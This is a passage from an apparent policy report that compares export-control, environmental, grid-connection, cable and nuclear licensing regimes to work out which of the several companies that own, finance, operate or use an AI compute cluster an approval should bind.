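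Either the data centre company or an exporter could file the request, but the approval was for a named end user at listed locations. The application had to cover the data centre company's ownership, current and expected customers, network, and physical and computer security. The company also had to accept visits from US officials. A committee from several government departments made the decision. The data centre company therefore both provided the information and was subject to inspection, whereas an ordinary export licence makes the supplier answer for a customer it may never have visited.

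BIS still had to decide which company the programme would treat as "the data centre". It addressed this in January 2025 in the AI Diffusion Rule, which required a licence for advanced chips going to any country, added controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models, and split the programme in two. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), BIS recognised that different companies might own the data centre, guard it, own its computing equipment, provide its computer security and use its computing power. The running example divides these roles in almost the same way.

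Universal status let companies from the United States and certain allied countries build data centres in much of the world under a single authorisation. National status was open to more companies but covered particular countries and limited how much computing power companies could install. Faegre Drinker (2025) says universal status was meant for data centres that own their computing capacity. Companies with universal status had to give BIS 60 days' notice before moving chips between countries.

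A company that owns and operates its chips, as Oracle does at Abilene, would have fitted this model well if its site had been abroad. Site A would not have, because the financing company that owns its chips has no engineers to secure them and a separate operator does that work. BIS had noticed that chip owners and operators were often different companies, but its most generous approval apparently still favoured companies that were both.

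There is little evidence of how well the data centre programme worked. BIS announced in May 2025, seven months after the programme began, that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. The November 2026 rule formally abolished both the Diffusion Rule and the data centre programme, though the general validated end-user programme remains. BIS also still vets recipients in advance in a narrower form. In July 2026, it announced that it was approving the government of the United Arab Emirates and certain companies to receive AI chips there without individual licences.

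### How far export control could serve as a model at home

Approving domestic clusters would need a different legal basis, probably a new statute from Congress. The Bureau of Industry and Security's power over a foreign data centre comes from the American chips inside it. If that power is in doubt when the chips stay in place and only the customer changes, export law is poorly suited to licensing a cluster whose chips never left the United States.

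The trigger for requiring a licence would also have to change. The remote access rule depends on who receives the computing power, so an operator could need a licence to let a restricted company use 800 chips for weather forecasts, but not to let an unrestricted developer train the world's most powerful model at the same site. A law concerned with the danger of a training run would have to be based on details of the run, which would require information from the developer. Export law provides that information only indirectly, through questions that the supplier asks the data centre and the data centre asks its customers.

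Two features would transfer better to a domestic rule. The export rule covers changes of use after delivery, which matters for clusters that switch between customers and kinds of work. It also counts linked sites together without relying on a bandwidth figure. A domestic version would need to go further by specifying which operator applies on behalf of a linked group and requiring the customer to tell each operator about the others.

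Requiring suppliers to collect customer information is also attractive, because a few companies sell most advanced AI chips and a data centre needs them more than they need any one data centre. But suppliers have the most leverage before delivery. Afterwards, they can refuse to sell the operator more chips, but they cannot inspect the server halls or stop a training run. The validated end-user programme handled this better by making site visits a condition of approval. A domestic licensing authority could do the same, provided the condition bound both the applicant and the company that controls access to the site.

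## Environmental and energy permits for data centre sites

Environmental regulators have dealt with sites that have separate owners and operators for decades. Their rules offer several ways to make the owner, the operator or both responsible. Data centres already need some environmental permits, mostly because of construction work and diesel generators.

### Two signatures on one application

In the United States, a company needs a permit to treat, store or dispose of hazardous waste. When one person owns the facility and another runs it, "it is the operator's duty to obtain a permit", but the owner must also sign the application (eCFR, title 40, section 270.10(b)). Data centres rarely need this permit, because they can usually send old batteries and waste fuel away before the storage time limits run out. The rule is therefore relevant here mainly as a model for dividing responsibility between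 an owner and an operator.

Anyone who signs a permit application must certify, under penalty of law, that it is true. In a 1982 proposal, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) pointed out that this applies to both the owner and the operator, since both sign. Signatories must also normally state that they directed or supervised the preparation of the documents, which is awkward for an owner that prepared none of them. For one kind of clean-up plan, EPA lets the owner make a weaker statement, based on its knowledge of the property and its questions to the people who run the site.

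If cluster approvals copied this rule, the cluster operator at Site A would apply and the owner would co-sign. But Site A has two owners, one for the building and one for the chips, so the law would have to specify which one must co-sign. The financing company has never met the engineers who secure the servers, so it could not honestly certify how they do it. It could certify how many chips it owns, where they are and who leases them, which would be useful to an authority because leases like those at Lake Mariner are mostly secret.

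### Permits for everyone who controls the building work

Builders who disturb an acre or more of land generally need a permit for the rainwater that runs off the site. EPA's current construction permit runs until 16 February 2027, though most states issue their own versions. Under EPA's permit, a party is an operator if it controls the construction plans, including the power to change them, or if it has day-to-day control of the work needed to comply with the permit. Every operator needs coverage, so a site often has at least two permit holders.

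A site owner and its contractor can share one pollution prevention plan and divide the tasks. The owner can rely on the contractor to maintain the silt fences, for example, but remains responsible for its own compliance if the contractor fails to maintain them.

At Site A, the site owner would normally need coverage because it controls the plans, and so would the main contractor because it controls the daily work. The financing company would not need it, because it only buys the servers. The developer would probably not need coverage if its contract let it only comment on the design, but it might if the contract let it order changes to the plans. At Hyperion, Meta would probably need coverage because it manages the construction.

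### When separately owned generators count as one source

Under the Clean Air Act, companies need permits before they build equipment that will emit significant air pollution. The rules are much stricter for a "major source", which must install the best available controls and model its effect on local air. A data centre usually counts as a major source at 250 tons a year of any one main pollutant, although the threshold is lower in areas with poor air quality.

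Suppose the site owner at Site A installs 36 diesel generators of 2.5 megawatts each. EPA's *Clean Air Act Resources for Data Centers*, a web page updated in October 2026, gives 500 hours a year as a default assumption for how long an emergency generator might run. If the engines emit 6.4 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilowatt-hour, roughly the federal limit for a common type of large diesel engine, the total is:

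90,000 kilowatts × 500 hours × 6.4 grams ≈ 288 tonnes, or about 317 US tons

The site would be a major source. If two companies each owned and ran 18 of the generators, and the regulator treated them separately, each would account for 159 tons and neither would be major. The site owner could also stay below the threshold by accepting a legal limit of 380 operating hours a year, which would bring the total to 241 tons. Regulators call a site limited in this way a synthetic minor source. Unlike dividing the ownership, limiting the hours reduces the pollution that the permit allows.

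To prevent this kind of splitting, EPA's rules treat equipment as one source if it belongs to the same industrial group, is on contiguous or adjacent property, and is under common control. All three conditions must hold. The regulations do not define control, but EPA (2018) gave its current interpretation in a letter to Pennsylvania's environmental agency about the company Meadowbrook Energy.

Meadowbrook planned to turn gas from a neighbouring landfill into fuel. The landfill expected to send Meadowbrook all its gas, and Meadowbrook would at first have no other supplier. EPA had previously considered many factors, such as shared staff, shared equipment and mutual dependence, and might have treated the two as one source on that basis. In the letter, EPA narrowed the test to "the power or authority of one entity to dictate decisions of the other", and counted only decisions that could affect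 whether air pollution rules apply or whether a company complies with them. Influence over those decisions does not meet the test. The landfill could burn its gas in its own flares if Meadowbrook refused to take it, so Meadowbrook could not force the landfill to break the law.

EPA's reasons were mainly practical. An official who signs for a combined source must certify that the whole source complies, but may be unable to do so for equipment another company runs. EPA also thought it unfair to hold one company liable for decisions it had no power to make. In *United States v. Bestfoods*, a 1998 case about parent companies, the Supreme Court had likewise focused on control over pollution-related operations.

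Companies that split ownership on paper may still meet the control test, because a contract or a shared parent company can give one company control of another's equipment. In the letter describing its new approach, EPA also wrote that nobody should use that approach to divide a source artificially and escape the stricter rules. But the letter does not bind the states, which issue most of the permits and decide each case on its facts.

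EPA has not revised this interpretation for data centres. *EPA Launches Clean Air Act Resource Hub for Data Center Developers* (Nasi and Wussow, 2026) dates the agency's web page for these developers to December 2025. The page still lists the Meadowbrook letter, a second 2018 letter on common control and a 2019 memorandum on the meaning of "adjacent".

In July 2026, EPA issued guidance exempting power plants with no grid connection from its acid rain programme. WilmerHale's *Islanded, But Not Unregulated or Unchallenged* (2026) notes that the guidance does not address other parts of the Clean Air Act. Earthjustice's *Letter to EPA on Acid Rain Program and Islanded Power Generation Facilities* argues that a plant that powers only one adjacent data centre is a "support facility" for it, even if a third party owns the data centre. Under the Meadowbrook letter, however, being a support facility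 shows only that the plant and the data centre belong to the same industrial group, not that they are under common control.

### Amazon, Duke Energy and the missing contract

North Carolina has applied the test to a data centre that Amazon is building in Richmond County. Amazon will run 588 emergency generators, and the utility Duke Energy will run another 57 on Amazon's land for up to a year, until the grid connection is ready. The state's environment department issued separate permits in August because different companies control the two groups of generators (NCDEQ, 2026). A department spokesperson said the generators met the location and industry conditions but not the one on control (WHQR, *Richmond County residents push stricter air quality standards*, 2026).

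The draft permits capped nitrogen oxides at 249.9 tons a year for Amazon and 39.9 for Duke, according to the North Carolina League of Conservation Voters' *Technical Comments Opposing Amazon’s and Duke Energy’s Draft Permits* (2026). The total of 289.8 tons is above the 250-ton threshold for stricter rules. Duke's engines come under the permit for its gas-fired power plant across the road, and an addition to an existing major source generally faces the stricter rules at 40 tons, which explains Duke's limit of 39.9.

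Opponents argue that Amazon controls Duke's engines. During the state's review, Duke acknowledged that the engines would serve a single customer, which would pay their entire cost. The final permit requires Duke to use the engines exclusively for Amazon. Under the old approach, these facts would have been strong evidence of common control. Under the Meadowbrook letter, they are much weaker evidence, because a company can pay for a service and depend on it without being able to dictate how the supplier complies with its permit.

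The contract between the two companies could show who controls the engines. Duke probably keeps control if Amazon may only ask for electricity, but if Amazon may order Duke to keep the engines running after they reach their fuel limit, Amazon can dictate whether Duke complies with that limit. Amazon said in its application that the contract does not determine how Duke will comply with its air permit, but the League believed in July that the regulator had neither requested nor received the contract. A lawyer for the Southern Environmental Law Center also urged the state to obtain it, according to Rives and Bennett (2026). Without it, the state would be relying on the companies' description of who controls the engines.

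NCDEQ argued that a combined permit might allow more pollution. This is plausible, because the 250-ton ceiling doesn't apply to a major source that has met the stricter requirements. But the opponents want the controls and air modelling that come with those requirements. The law centre challenged both permits on 25 September, according to the Richmond County Daily Journal's *Environmental group challenges Amazon, Duke Energy air permits*.

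A similar dispute in San Antonio, Texas, has reached federal court. The data centre company Vantage and the power company VoltaGrid obtained four minor-source permits for two gas plants and 151 backup generators at two campuses, according to the Environmental Integrity Project's *Environmental Groups Take Legal Action Against Illegal Data Center and Power Plant*. The group and two others sued on 21 September 2026. They calculate that the projects could emit about 5,600 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. Split equally among four permits, that is 1,400 tons each, still too much for a minor source, so splitting alone cannot explain the permits. The groups presumably also dispute the operating limits or emission estimates behind them.

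Splitting may also become harder for neighbours to discover. In Covington, Georgia, ServerFarm applied for 37 backup generators and VoltaGrid for 33 gas generators at the same data centre. Rives (2026) reported in *Air permits for data centers heated topic ahead of EPA rule revision* that local activists began investigating after the state posted a public notice, and that their evidence led regulators to order VoltaGrid to stop work. EPA has proposed letting states decide whether to give such notice for minor-source permits. A company that divided its equipment to qualify for minor permits might then avoid public notice as well as the stricter pollution rules.

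### England: several operators in one installation

In English law, the Environmental Permitting Regulations 2016 define the operator as the person who has control over the operation of a facility, or who will have control once it opens. The owner does not have to co-sign the permit application. Under official guidance, the relevant factors are who runs the plant day to day, who can appoint and remove key staff, who makes the important spending decisions and who would take charge in an emergency.

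According to *Data Centre FAQ* (Tee, 2018), a working draft from England's regulator, the Environment Agency, data centres usually need a permit when their generators have a combined thermal input of more than 50 megawatts. Thermal input measures the energy in the fuel, not the electricity produced. At 40% efficiency, each of Site A's generators would count as 6.25 megawatts, and all 36 together as 225 megawatts. Smaller groups of generators may still need a permit under separate rules.

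The operator of the generators need not be the company that uses the servers. In its *Notice of a Civil Penalty* (2016), the Environment Agency fined Digital Realty, which rents out data centre space, £612.71 as the operator of a site's backup generators. The fine concerned emissions trading rather than the 50-megawatt permit. At Site A, the operator would probably be the site owner, unless the owner had hired another company to run the generators and given it real control of them.

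The 50-megawatt rule adds together generators that the same operator runs on the same site, which again gives companies a reason to split them among several operators. Seven of Site A's generators total 43.75 megawatts, so the site owner would need at least six separate operators to keep each below the threshold. Using six companies that existed only on paper would not help, because the site owner would still control the generators in practice.

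Equipment run by separate operators may count as one installation if it is technically connected. Each operator then needs its own permit for the part it controls. No company has to certify another's equipment, which was EPA's concern in the Meadowbrook case. But the permits must define exactly where one operator's responsibility ends and the next one's begins, for example along a shared fuel pipe.

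At Park Royal in London, the Environment Agency treated two data centres with 17 and 20 generators as a single installation because the same company owned and operated the whole site and the buildings shared a boundary, drainage, electricity, fuel and roads (*Permit YP3329SB*). Its *Decision Document YP3329SB* (2024) adds that the Agency would regard "a company’s individual campus or obvious standalone boundary as a single site".

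The Environment Agency reached the opposite result at EC3, a data centre belonging to Ark. Its *Decision Document* (2025) found that EC3 was a separate installation because it had its own fuel store, it was managed separately from two related data centres, EC1 and EC2, and the three had no technical connection. A company that wanted separate treatment could copy these features, but it would have to pay for duplicate tanks and management, so splitting would cost more than signing a new lease.

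### Germany's split between the building and the IT

Germany's Energy Efficiency Act, which took effect in November 2023, suits shared clusters better because it separates the duties of a data centre's operator from those of an operator of information technology inside it, such as a customer that rents space for its own servers. The governing coalition agreed in 2025 to cut the act back to what EU law requires, so some of the following duties may have changed.

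Data centre operators and IT operators must both set up an energy or environmental management system, which includes measuring their electricity use and looking for ways to reduce it. As enacted, the act requires outside certification from 2026 for data centres with a connected load of at least 1 megawatt and for IT operators with at least 500 kilowatts. At Site A, the site owner would have the data centre operator's duty if it ran the building, and the cluster operator would have the IT operator's duty. The financing company would probably have neither, because it owns the servers without running them. The same is probably true of a developer that only rented computing time.

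The data centre operator alone must meet the building's targets, including those for waste heat reuse and power usage effectiveness (PUE). PUE is the site's total electricity use divided by that of its IT equipment. A data centre that opens from July 2026 must reach a PUE of 1.2 or less within two years.

The site owner controls the cooling but not how heavily its tenant uses the chips. Suppose the servers draw 63 megawatts and everything else draws 12. The PUE is 75 ÷ 63, or 1.19. If the developer finishes its training run and the servers drop to 20 megawatts while everything else still draws 8, the PUE rises to 1.4. The target covers a whole year, so a short gap between runs would matter little, but a long one could put the site owner in breach because of a decision by its tenant's customer. The owner could protect itself in the lease.

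### EU reporting on energy use

Article 12 of the EU's 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive requires member states to make "owners and operators" of data centres publish energy information if the installed IT equipment has a power demand of at least 500 kilowatts. It does not specify who must publish the information when the owner and operator are different companies. A 2024 Commission regulation makes the operator responsible for sending the information, which includes total energy use, water use and reused heat, to a European database. The first deadline was in September 2024, and later deadlines fall on 15 May each year.

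This is a reporting requirement rather than an approval process, and the operator does not have to say what its customers are training. The regulation distinguishes data centres where customers manage their own servers from those where the operator also provides the servers. Site A is the first kind if the site owner runs the building and the cluster operator is its tenant. The site owner could then report electricity use from its own meters but would need its tenant's help to describe the servers.

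The table applies each test to Site A, assuming that the site owner runs the building and its generators.

| Regime | Test | Responsible at Site A |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US hazardous waste permit | Operation, with a second signature based on title | Whoever runs the waste facility applies; its owner also signs |
| US construction stormwater permit | Control over plans or daily work | Site owner and main contractor |
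| US air permit | Power to dictate decisions that affect compliance | Site owner, for its generators |
| English environmental permit | Actual control of operations | Site owner, for its generators |
| German energy management duties | Running the building or running the IT | Site owner and cluster operator, separately |
| EU energy reporting | Operating the data centre | Site owner |

The developer does not appear in the table because it controls neither the generators nor the building. Under the air permit test, Sites A and B would also count as separate if they were far apart, whatever their owners agreed. Regulators have not set an exact distance at which data centres stop being adjacent, as National Law Review notes, but two sites in different regions would not count as adjacent.

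A common control test for clusters would therefore need to replace adjacency with another criterion, such as a shared training job. It could keep EPA's criterion for control, which is the power to dictate the decisions that determine whether the rules apply. Under a threshold of 100,000 chips, the developer would have that power because it decides whether the two halves of the cluster work together. But the developer still could not certify the locks at Site B, so the test would work better with separate permits for each operator, as in England, than with one signature for the whole cluster.

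## Approvals attached to the point of connection

Environmental permits mostly bind whoever controls the equipment. An approval can instead bind the company that asks to join a shared network. The network's owner needs the company's name to bill it, and can refuse to connect it until it meets the conditions. Electricity grids and undersea cables use versions of this approach.

### Federal rules for large electricity users

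In the United States, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates electricity transmission between states, while state commissions regulate sales to final users such as data centres. In October 2025 the Energy Secretary directed FERC to consider national rules for connecting large users, generally those above 20 megawatts, according to FERC's *Docket No. RM26-4-000*. Site A in the running example would draw about 75 megawatts including cooling.

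On 18 June 2026, FERC ordered six regional grid operators to defend their existing rules or propose changes. It chose not to write a national rule, as Goldberg reported in *FERC Orders Revisions Of Data Center Grid Access Policies* (2026). Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026) reports that all six have filed proposals. Comment periods were still open at the start of December, so the proposals are not yet binding.

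One of the six is PJM, the country's largest grid operator. FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026), addressed to PJM, suggests defining a "large load" as a new commercial or industrial customer at a single site with a peak demand of at least 50 megawatts and a high-voltage connection. Site A would probably qualify. New York's grid operator proposes combining sites that are within two miles and two electrical junctions of each other. Neither definition would combine Sites A and B if they were in different regions, no matter how fast the fibre between them was.

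FERC's order puts the duties to PJM on the "Eligible Customer", the company that takes transmission service on the data centre's behalf. This would normally be a utility or another electricity supplier. A data centre can fill this role itself only where state law or a voluntary offer lets it buy transmission separately from electricity.

FERC's preliminary view was that this customer should send PJM hourly forecasts and live data, and pay for equipment that lets PJM disconnect the load remotely. A supplier would have to get the forecasts from the site owner, who would get them from the cluster operator, who might have to ask the developer when the next training run starts. FERC wanted PJM to put these terms in a standard contract with the transmission customer, because PJM might not be able to enforce them otherwise. The companies inside the building would be bound only through their own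 contracts with the supplier or with each other.

This arrangement is indirect because federal power is limited. FERC's order leaves the terms of retail sales, the choice of site and the construction of the data centre to the states. In October 2026 FERC rejected most of a PJM plan for curtailing large loads that lacked matching new generation, finding that the plan intruded on state jurisdiction and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). If FERC cannot readily use grid rules to decide which data centres lose power in a shortage, it would have even more trouble using them to decide which models a data centre may train.

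### Data centres beside power plants in PJM

Some data centres connect to an adjacent power plant instead of directly to the grid. The plant then holds the point of connection, and the data centre is behind it. FERC calls this co-located load.

In December 2025 FERC found PJM's rules for these arrangements unfair, partly because PJM had no standard way to charge for the grid services that such data centres use. Mondaq's *FERC Directs PJM To Facilitate Faster Integration Of Large Electric Loads* explains that the Eligible Customer now pays these charges. This customer must pay towards keeping the grid's frequency steady and restarting the grid after a blackout, even when the data centre draws no power from it.

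FERC also required three new kinds of transmission service for customers willing to limit what they take from the grid. One lasts only until the necessary upgrades are finished. Another guarantees a fixed number of megawatts and forbids the customer to take more. The third sets a contracted amount but does not guarantee it. According to National Law Review's *FERC Takes Further Action on Co-Located Load* (2026), FERC largely upheld the order in June 2026 but opened the new services to more customers with their own generators. It also exempted certain plants that produce both heat and power from a 50-megawatt limit on how much of their own generation customers may subtract from their grid demand.

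PJM's proposed terms for these services, filed on 16 November 2026, are an example of a duty to stop attached to a connection. Customers would have to show that they can reduce their demand within five minutes of an instruction, according to Holland & Knight. The first failure would suspend the service for 120 days, and the second would end it. PJM has asked for the new services to take effect on 16 March 2027.

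Suppose Site A stood beside a power plant and relied on one of these services. The supplier would make the promise to PJM, but only the cluster operator or the developer could slow the chips in an orderly way. If they ignored an instruction, the whole site, including any tenant that had obeyed, could be limited to the neighbouring plant's output for four months. The penalty is crude, but it applies without anyone having to determine which company was at fault. It also gives the supplier a strong reason to demand the right to cut the power itself.

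If the two sites were training one model by ordinary methods, an instruction to Site A could also stall the chips at Site B, even if Site B were on another grid with plenty of electricity.

### Who applies for a connection in Texas

Most of Texas has its own grid, which is run by the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) and is largely outside FERC's authority, so the state can put duties directly on the data centre's side of the connection. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6*, enacted in 2025, applies to a "large load customer", which includes the entity requesting the connection and any successor to its interest.

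The law covers new or expanded connections where the total load at a single site exceeds 75 megawatts, or a lower threshold if the state's Public Utility Commission chooses one. Site A is almost exactly at the 75-megawatt limit. A developer could stay below it by putting 40,000 chips at each of three sites. Each site would draw about 50 megawatts, and the three could still work together as a cluster of 120,000 chips.

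An applicant must show that it controls the site through ownership, a lease or another legal interest that the commission accepts. Either the site owner or its tenant could therefore apply, with no legal preference between them. Some applicants to Batch Zero, ERCOT's first group study of large connections, also had to post financial security and supply a notarised attestation, according to Mondaq's *PUCT Approves "Batch Zero" Framework* (2026).

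The commission's staff proposed a standard connection agreement in November 2026. National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* reports that the customer would sign it with its utility, or with two utilities if one sells the electricity and another provides the transmission. A chip owner or developer would not sign unless it was also the customer. ERCOT and the commission's staff could audit the information the customer supplies.

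Senate Bill 6 requires two main disclosures. The customer must tell the utility about any similar request elsewhere in Texas whose approval would lead it to change, delay or withdraw this one. The customer must also disclose backup generators that can supply at least half of the site's demand and cannot export power to the grid. The proposed agreement adds data on water and energy use. The statute does not require the customer to name its tenants, count its chips or describe the workload.

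The duty to disclose similar requests is a response to speculative applications. By August 2026 ERCOT's queue reportedly held more than 1,800 projects totalling over 474 gigawatts, about five times the highest demand the Texas grid has ever met. Many companies had presumably asked for power in several places and meant to use only one. The disclosure would not reveal a cluster divided between two Texas sites, though, because the developer wants both halves and approval of one would not lead anyone to withdraw the other. The two requests would also probably come from different customers.

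The commission adopted its connection standards on 18 September 2026. It had dropped a non-refundable fee from its March draft and extended the deadlines for starting to draw power, according to *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection* (DiGangi, 2026). By then, ERCOT had paused both Batch Zero and its approvals for data centres of 75 megawatts or more to start drawing power, after the governor ordered an audit on 3 August of data centres seeking connections. National Law Review found no public sign by 28 November that ERCOT had lifted this pause. ERCOT's reports are due on 10 December.

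National Law Review's *Texas Governor Directs a Halt on Data Center Permitting* (2026) describes a separate halt on environmental permits, which ran from 21 September to mid-November. A company may therefore have every permit it needs to build a data centre in Texas and still be unable to switch it on. An authority that controls the connection can stop a project at a late stage without revoking anything, although by then the companies may have bought the chips.

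### Who cuts demand in an emergency

ERCOT normally gives emergency orders to the utility rather than directly to a data centre, and the utility carries them out. For most large users that joined the high-voltage grid after 2025, the utility must have a plan for cutting their demand when ERCOT orders blackouts to protect the grid, and must install any necessary equipment before connecting them. It must consult the customer where feasible but does not need the customer's agreement, so it can cut the power even if the companies in the building disagree about who should act.

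Once ERCOT has used nearly all the reserves it can buy on the market, it may also direct the utility to require customers with enough backup generation either to run their generators or to reduce demand. Site A would fall under this rule because its 36 generators can produce 90 megawatts. The training run could continue on diesel, but Senate Bill 6 does not override pollution limits. If the site owner had accepted a cap on the generators' running hours in its air permit and had already used those hours, it would have to reduce demand instead.

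ERCOT also offers connections that involve more frequent control. A user in Batch Zero can draw a guaranteed amount of power at any time, and more when the grid has room if it follows ERCOT's instructions on the extra. Somebody at the site must then be able to adjust the chips' consumption throughout the year. The landlord cannot do this, because it can open a breaker but has no way to slow a training job by, for example, 20%.

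Some businesses objected when the commission considered rules on how large computing loads should behave during voltage disturbances. One commenter quoted by Utility Dive called it "completely inappropriate" for ERCOT to directly regulate companies that do not trade in the wholesale market. A lawyer on the commission's staff replied that ERCOT did not need explicit authority from the legislature, because the commission could delegate its own authority. The argument matters for shared clusters because the company easiest to regulate through the connection may have no other relationship with the regulator.

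### When the electricity user is a tenant

Senate Bill 6 has no special rule for tenants. If the owner of Site A requested the connection, the owner is the large load customer, and the cluster operator renting the hall has no duty of its own under the definition. The owner therefore needs a lease that lets it reduce the operator's demand. If the operator leased the whole building and requested the connection, the operator would be the customer, and the landlord might have no duty. The definition only lists what a large load customer "includes", so the commission might be able to add other companies.

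The law's treatment of successors helps when the company holding the connection is replaced. Suppose Fluidstack had requested the connection at a Texas site with a contract like Lake Mariner's, then defaulted, and Google took over the lease. If Google also acquired the rights under the connection agreement, it would probably become the customer under the law without a new application. But if the landlord held the connection, the landlord would remain the customer, and the state might never learn that a different company was running the machines.

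When a data centre sits beside an existing power plant, Texas makes the power company the applicant rather than the data centre. The company must notify ERCOT before the plant starts supplying a large new user directly. ERCOT has 120 days to study the effects once it has the information it needs, and the commission then has 60 days to approve the arrangement, reject it or impose conditions. If the commission misses the deadline, the arrangement is deemed approved.

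The conditions may require the data centre to reduce its demand even though it was not the applicant. *Texas approves AI data center co-location next to wind farm* (Wilden, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the commission approved an AI data centre beside a wind farm on terms that included rapid cuts in demand during grid emergencies. Only the commission, ERCOT, the utility and parties to the supply arrangement may take part in the proceeding. If a site owner had made the arrangement, the cluster operator renting its hall could have to accept conditions that it had no right to contest.

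### Dividing reliability duties in writing

Several companies often share the work of running one part of the grid, and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) has a procedure for such arrangements. NERC writes reliability standards that become mandatory in the United States once FERC approves them. The standards apply to companies that NERC has registered for a particular function, such as owning a generator or operating transmission lines.

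NERC's Rules of Procedure allow two kinds of shared registration. In a joint registration, one company registers on behalf of its members or related companies and accepts all their compliance duties for a function. This resembles a lead applicant that also accepts the group's liability. In a coordinated functional registration, each company registers and keeps its own liability, and a written agreement specifies which requirements each must meet.

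At Site A, a coordinated registration might make the site owner responsible for keeping the electrical equipment connected during a voltage dip and the cluster operator responsible for forecasting demand. If the forecasts were wrong, the regulator would pursue only the operator, whereas under a joint registration by the site owner it would pursue the site owner.

The agreement is supposed to assign every requirement to a company. NERC and its regional bodies check that it allocates the duties, but they do not otherwise approve its terms. If a regional body cannot tell which company was responsible for a breached requirement, it investigates and decides which to penalise. The rules do not automatically make every signatory liable for a requirement the agreement fails to assign. This spares companies from being penalised for each other's mistakes, but the companies write the agreement themselves,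 and a vague one can delay enforcement.

NERC's standards have traditionally not covered data centres that only consume electricity, because its registration categories were designed for companies that produce, move or supply it. The reliability section of the Federal Power Act is broader and includes "users" of the high-voltage system. In September 2025 NERC issued recommendations on how the industry should study, connect and operate large loads. In March 2026 it published an assessment of gaps in its standards for these loads, and in May a draft guideline on reducing the risks. FERC cited all three in its June order to PJM.

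Recommendations and guidelines do not create enforceable duties. To penalise a data centre for breaking a standard, NERC would have to register it, and FERC must approve changes to the registration criteria. NERC would also have to decide which company to register. It already has separate categories for generator owners and generator operators. If it divided computing loads in a similar way, it would still have to specify whether "owner" meant the owner of the building or of the chips. The building's owner is probably the better choice for grid reliability, since the building's backup power system often determines whether the site stays connected during a disturbance.

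Without waiting for NERC, the grid operator PJM filed its own proposed terms for keeping large computing loads connected during disturbances, citing an incident on 22 July 2026, according to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC* (2026).

### Licences for undersea cables

Undersea cables resemble the link between Sites A and B more closely, because they carry data and often have several owners. The Cable Landing License Act of 1921 requires a licence to land or operate a cable between the United States and a foreign country, which the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) now issues. Several telecoms and technology companies may pay for a cable together, while a different company at each end runs the landing station, the building where the cable joins the land network.

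The FCC requires a company to join the cable licence if it controls a landing station in the United States, or if it owns or controls at least 5% of the cable system and uses the system's American landing points. A company with 3% and no control of a landing station can stay out, as can one with 30% that uses only a branch between Japan and the Philippines. The rule leaves out small investors but stops the consortium from putting everything in the name of one shell company.

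The members that do join share one licence. They may choose one "Responsible Licensee" to report cable outages on behalf of the others.

This test can miss the company that controls the signals. Terminal equipment at each end of a cable sends and receives the light that carries data through the fibre. On many modern cables, customers who buy or lease capacity install their own terminal equipment, so one cable may have several sets with different owners. Such a customer can own less than 5% of the cable, or none of it, and still decide what travels over its part.

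To address this, the FCC in August 2025 barred licensees from making or extending capacity deals that would let a company under the control of a foreign adversary, such as China, install, own or manage terminal equipment on a cable landing in the United States. It also proposed to license the owners and operators of terminal equipment through a blanket licence with standard conditions. Under the proposal, these companies would answer directly to the FCC, whereas the ban applies to the licensees that sell them capacity.

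### The fibre link between Sites A and B

Suppose a telecoms carrier owns the fibre between Sites A and B, each site's operator owns the terminal equipment at its end, and the developer pays for the link. An authority could borrow any of three tests to decide who is legally responsible for the link.

| Test | Who would be responsible | What they know about the run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who requested the connection, as in Texas | Whoever ordered the link: the developer or one of the operators | Everything, if the developer ordered it; otherwise mainly one site |
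| Who owns at least 5% of the link or controls the building where it ends | The carrier, and the site owner or operator at each end | The carrier knows only how much data passes and between which addresses |
| Who owns the terminal equipment | Both operators | Each can probably recognise training at its own site, but not its purpose |

The connection test is attractive because it can identify the developer directly, but the companies could easily change whom it identifies. If the operator at Site A ordered the link and added the cost to the developer's bill, the developer would no longer be the applicant. This is less of a problem for Texas because its main concern is electricity demand, which is the same whoever signs.

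The ownership test reliably identifies the carrier. Making the carrier responsible for the cluster would achieve little, however, because it can disconnect the link but cannot tell what the link is used for.

The terminal equipment test is better for identifying companies that can act. Each operator knows that its chips are linked to another site and could be required to name that site in its application. The authority would then know that the two sites might form one cluster, but would still need the developer to confirm it.

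Electricity and training differ more fundamentally in how they cause harm. Sudden demand harms the grid through the connection itself, so a regulator can measure the problem at the meter and stop it by opening a breaker. The danger of a training run comes from the model it produces, and the traffic on a link is a poor guide to that danger, just as bandwidth is a poor way to define a cluster.

A connection could still serve as a checkpoint without making its holder responsible for everything. The carrier might have to obtain an approval number from the developer before activating a new high-capacity link between two AI data centres, much as ERCOT must approve a large user before it starts drawing power. The carrier would check that the number was valid and covered both sites, which it could do without knowing anything about the workload. The developer would be responsible for the training,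 and each operator for its own machines. They could divide the remaining duties in writing, as companies do under NERC's rules, though an authority would be wise to specify who is liable for anything the agreement leaves out.

Attaching approval to the point of connection would work best for new links that a company has to order from somebody else. When a developer joins two sites over fibre that is already active, no carrier receives a request it could refuse. A company that owns both data centres and the fibre between them would not need to request a connection either, so the authority would have to require that company itself to seek approval.

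## Safety licences and certificates with several duty holders

An approval attached to a connection binds whoever orders the connection. Most safety regulators instead start from the dangerous thing, such as a reactor or an aircraft, and then have to choose which of the companies that own, finance and run it should be responsible. The rules for nuclear plants, offshore oil, high-rise housing, leased aircraft and assembled machinery assign that responsibility in four different ways.

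### Nuclear plants with several owners

American electricity companies often build nuclear plants together because few can afford one alone. One company usually runs the plant, while the others pay their share and receive some of the electricity. In the 1970s the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had to decide whether the companies that did not run the plant belonged on the licence. One of its licensing boards held in 1977 that they did not. An appeal board overruled that decision in 1978, in a case about the Marble Hill plant in Indiana, and held that every co-owner must apply for the licence.

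According to NRC (1983), a staff digest of past decisions, the appeal board reasoned that leaving owners out could have cast doubt on large parts of the NRC's authority and did not fit the safety concerns behind the Atomic Energy Act. An unlicensed owner might, for example, have refused to pay for a repair, and the NRC would have had little direct power over it. According to NRC's *Notice of Issuance of Construction Permits*, the Marble Hill permits went to both owners, Public Service Company of Indiana and Wabash Valley Power Association.

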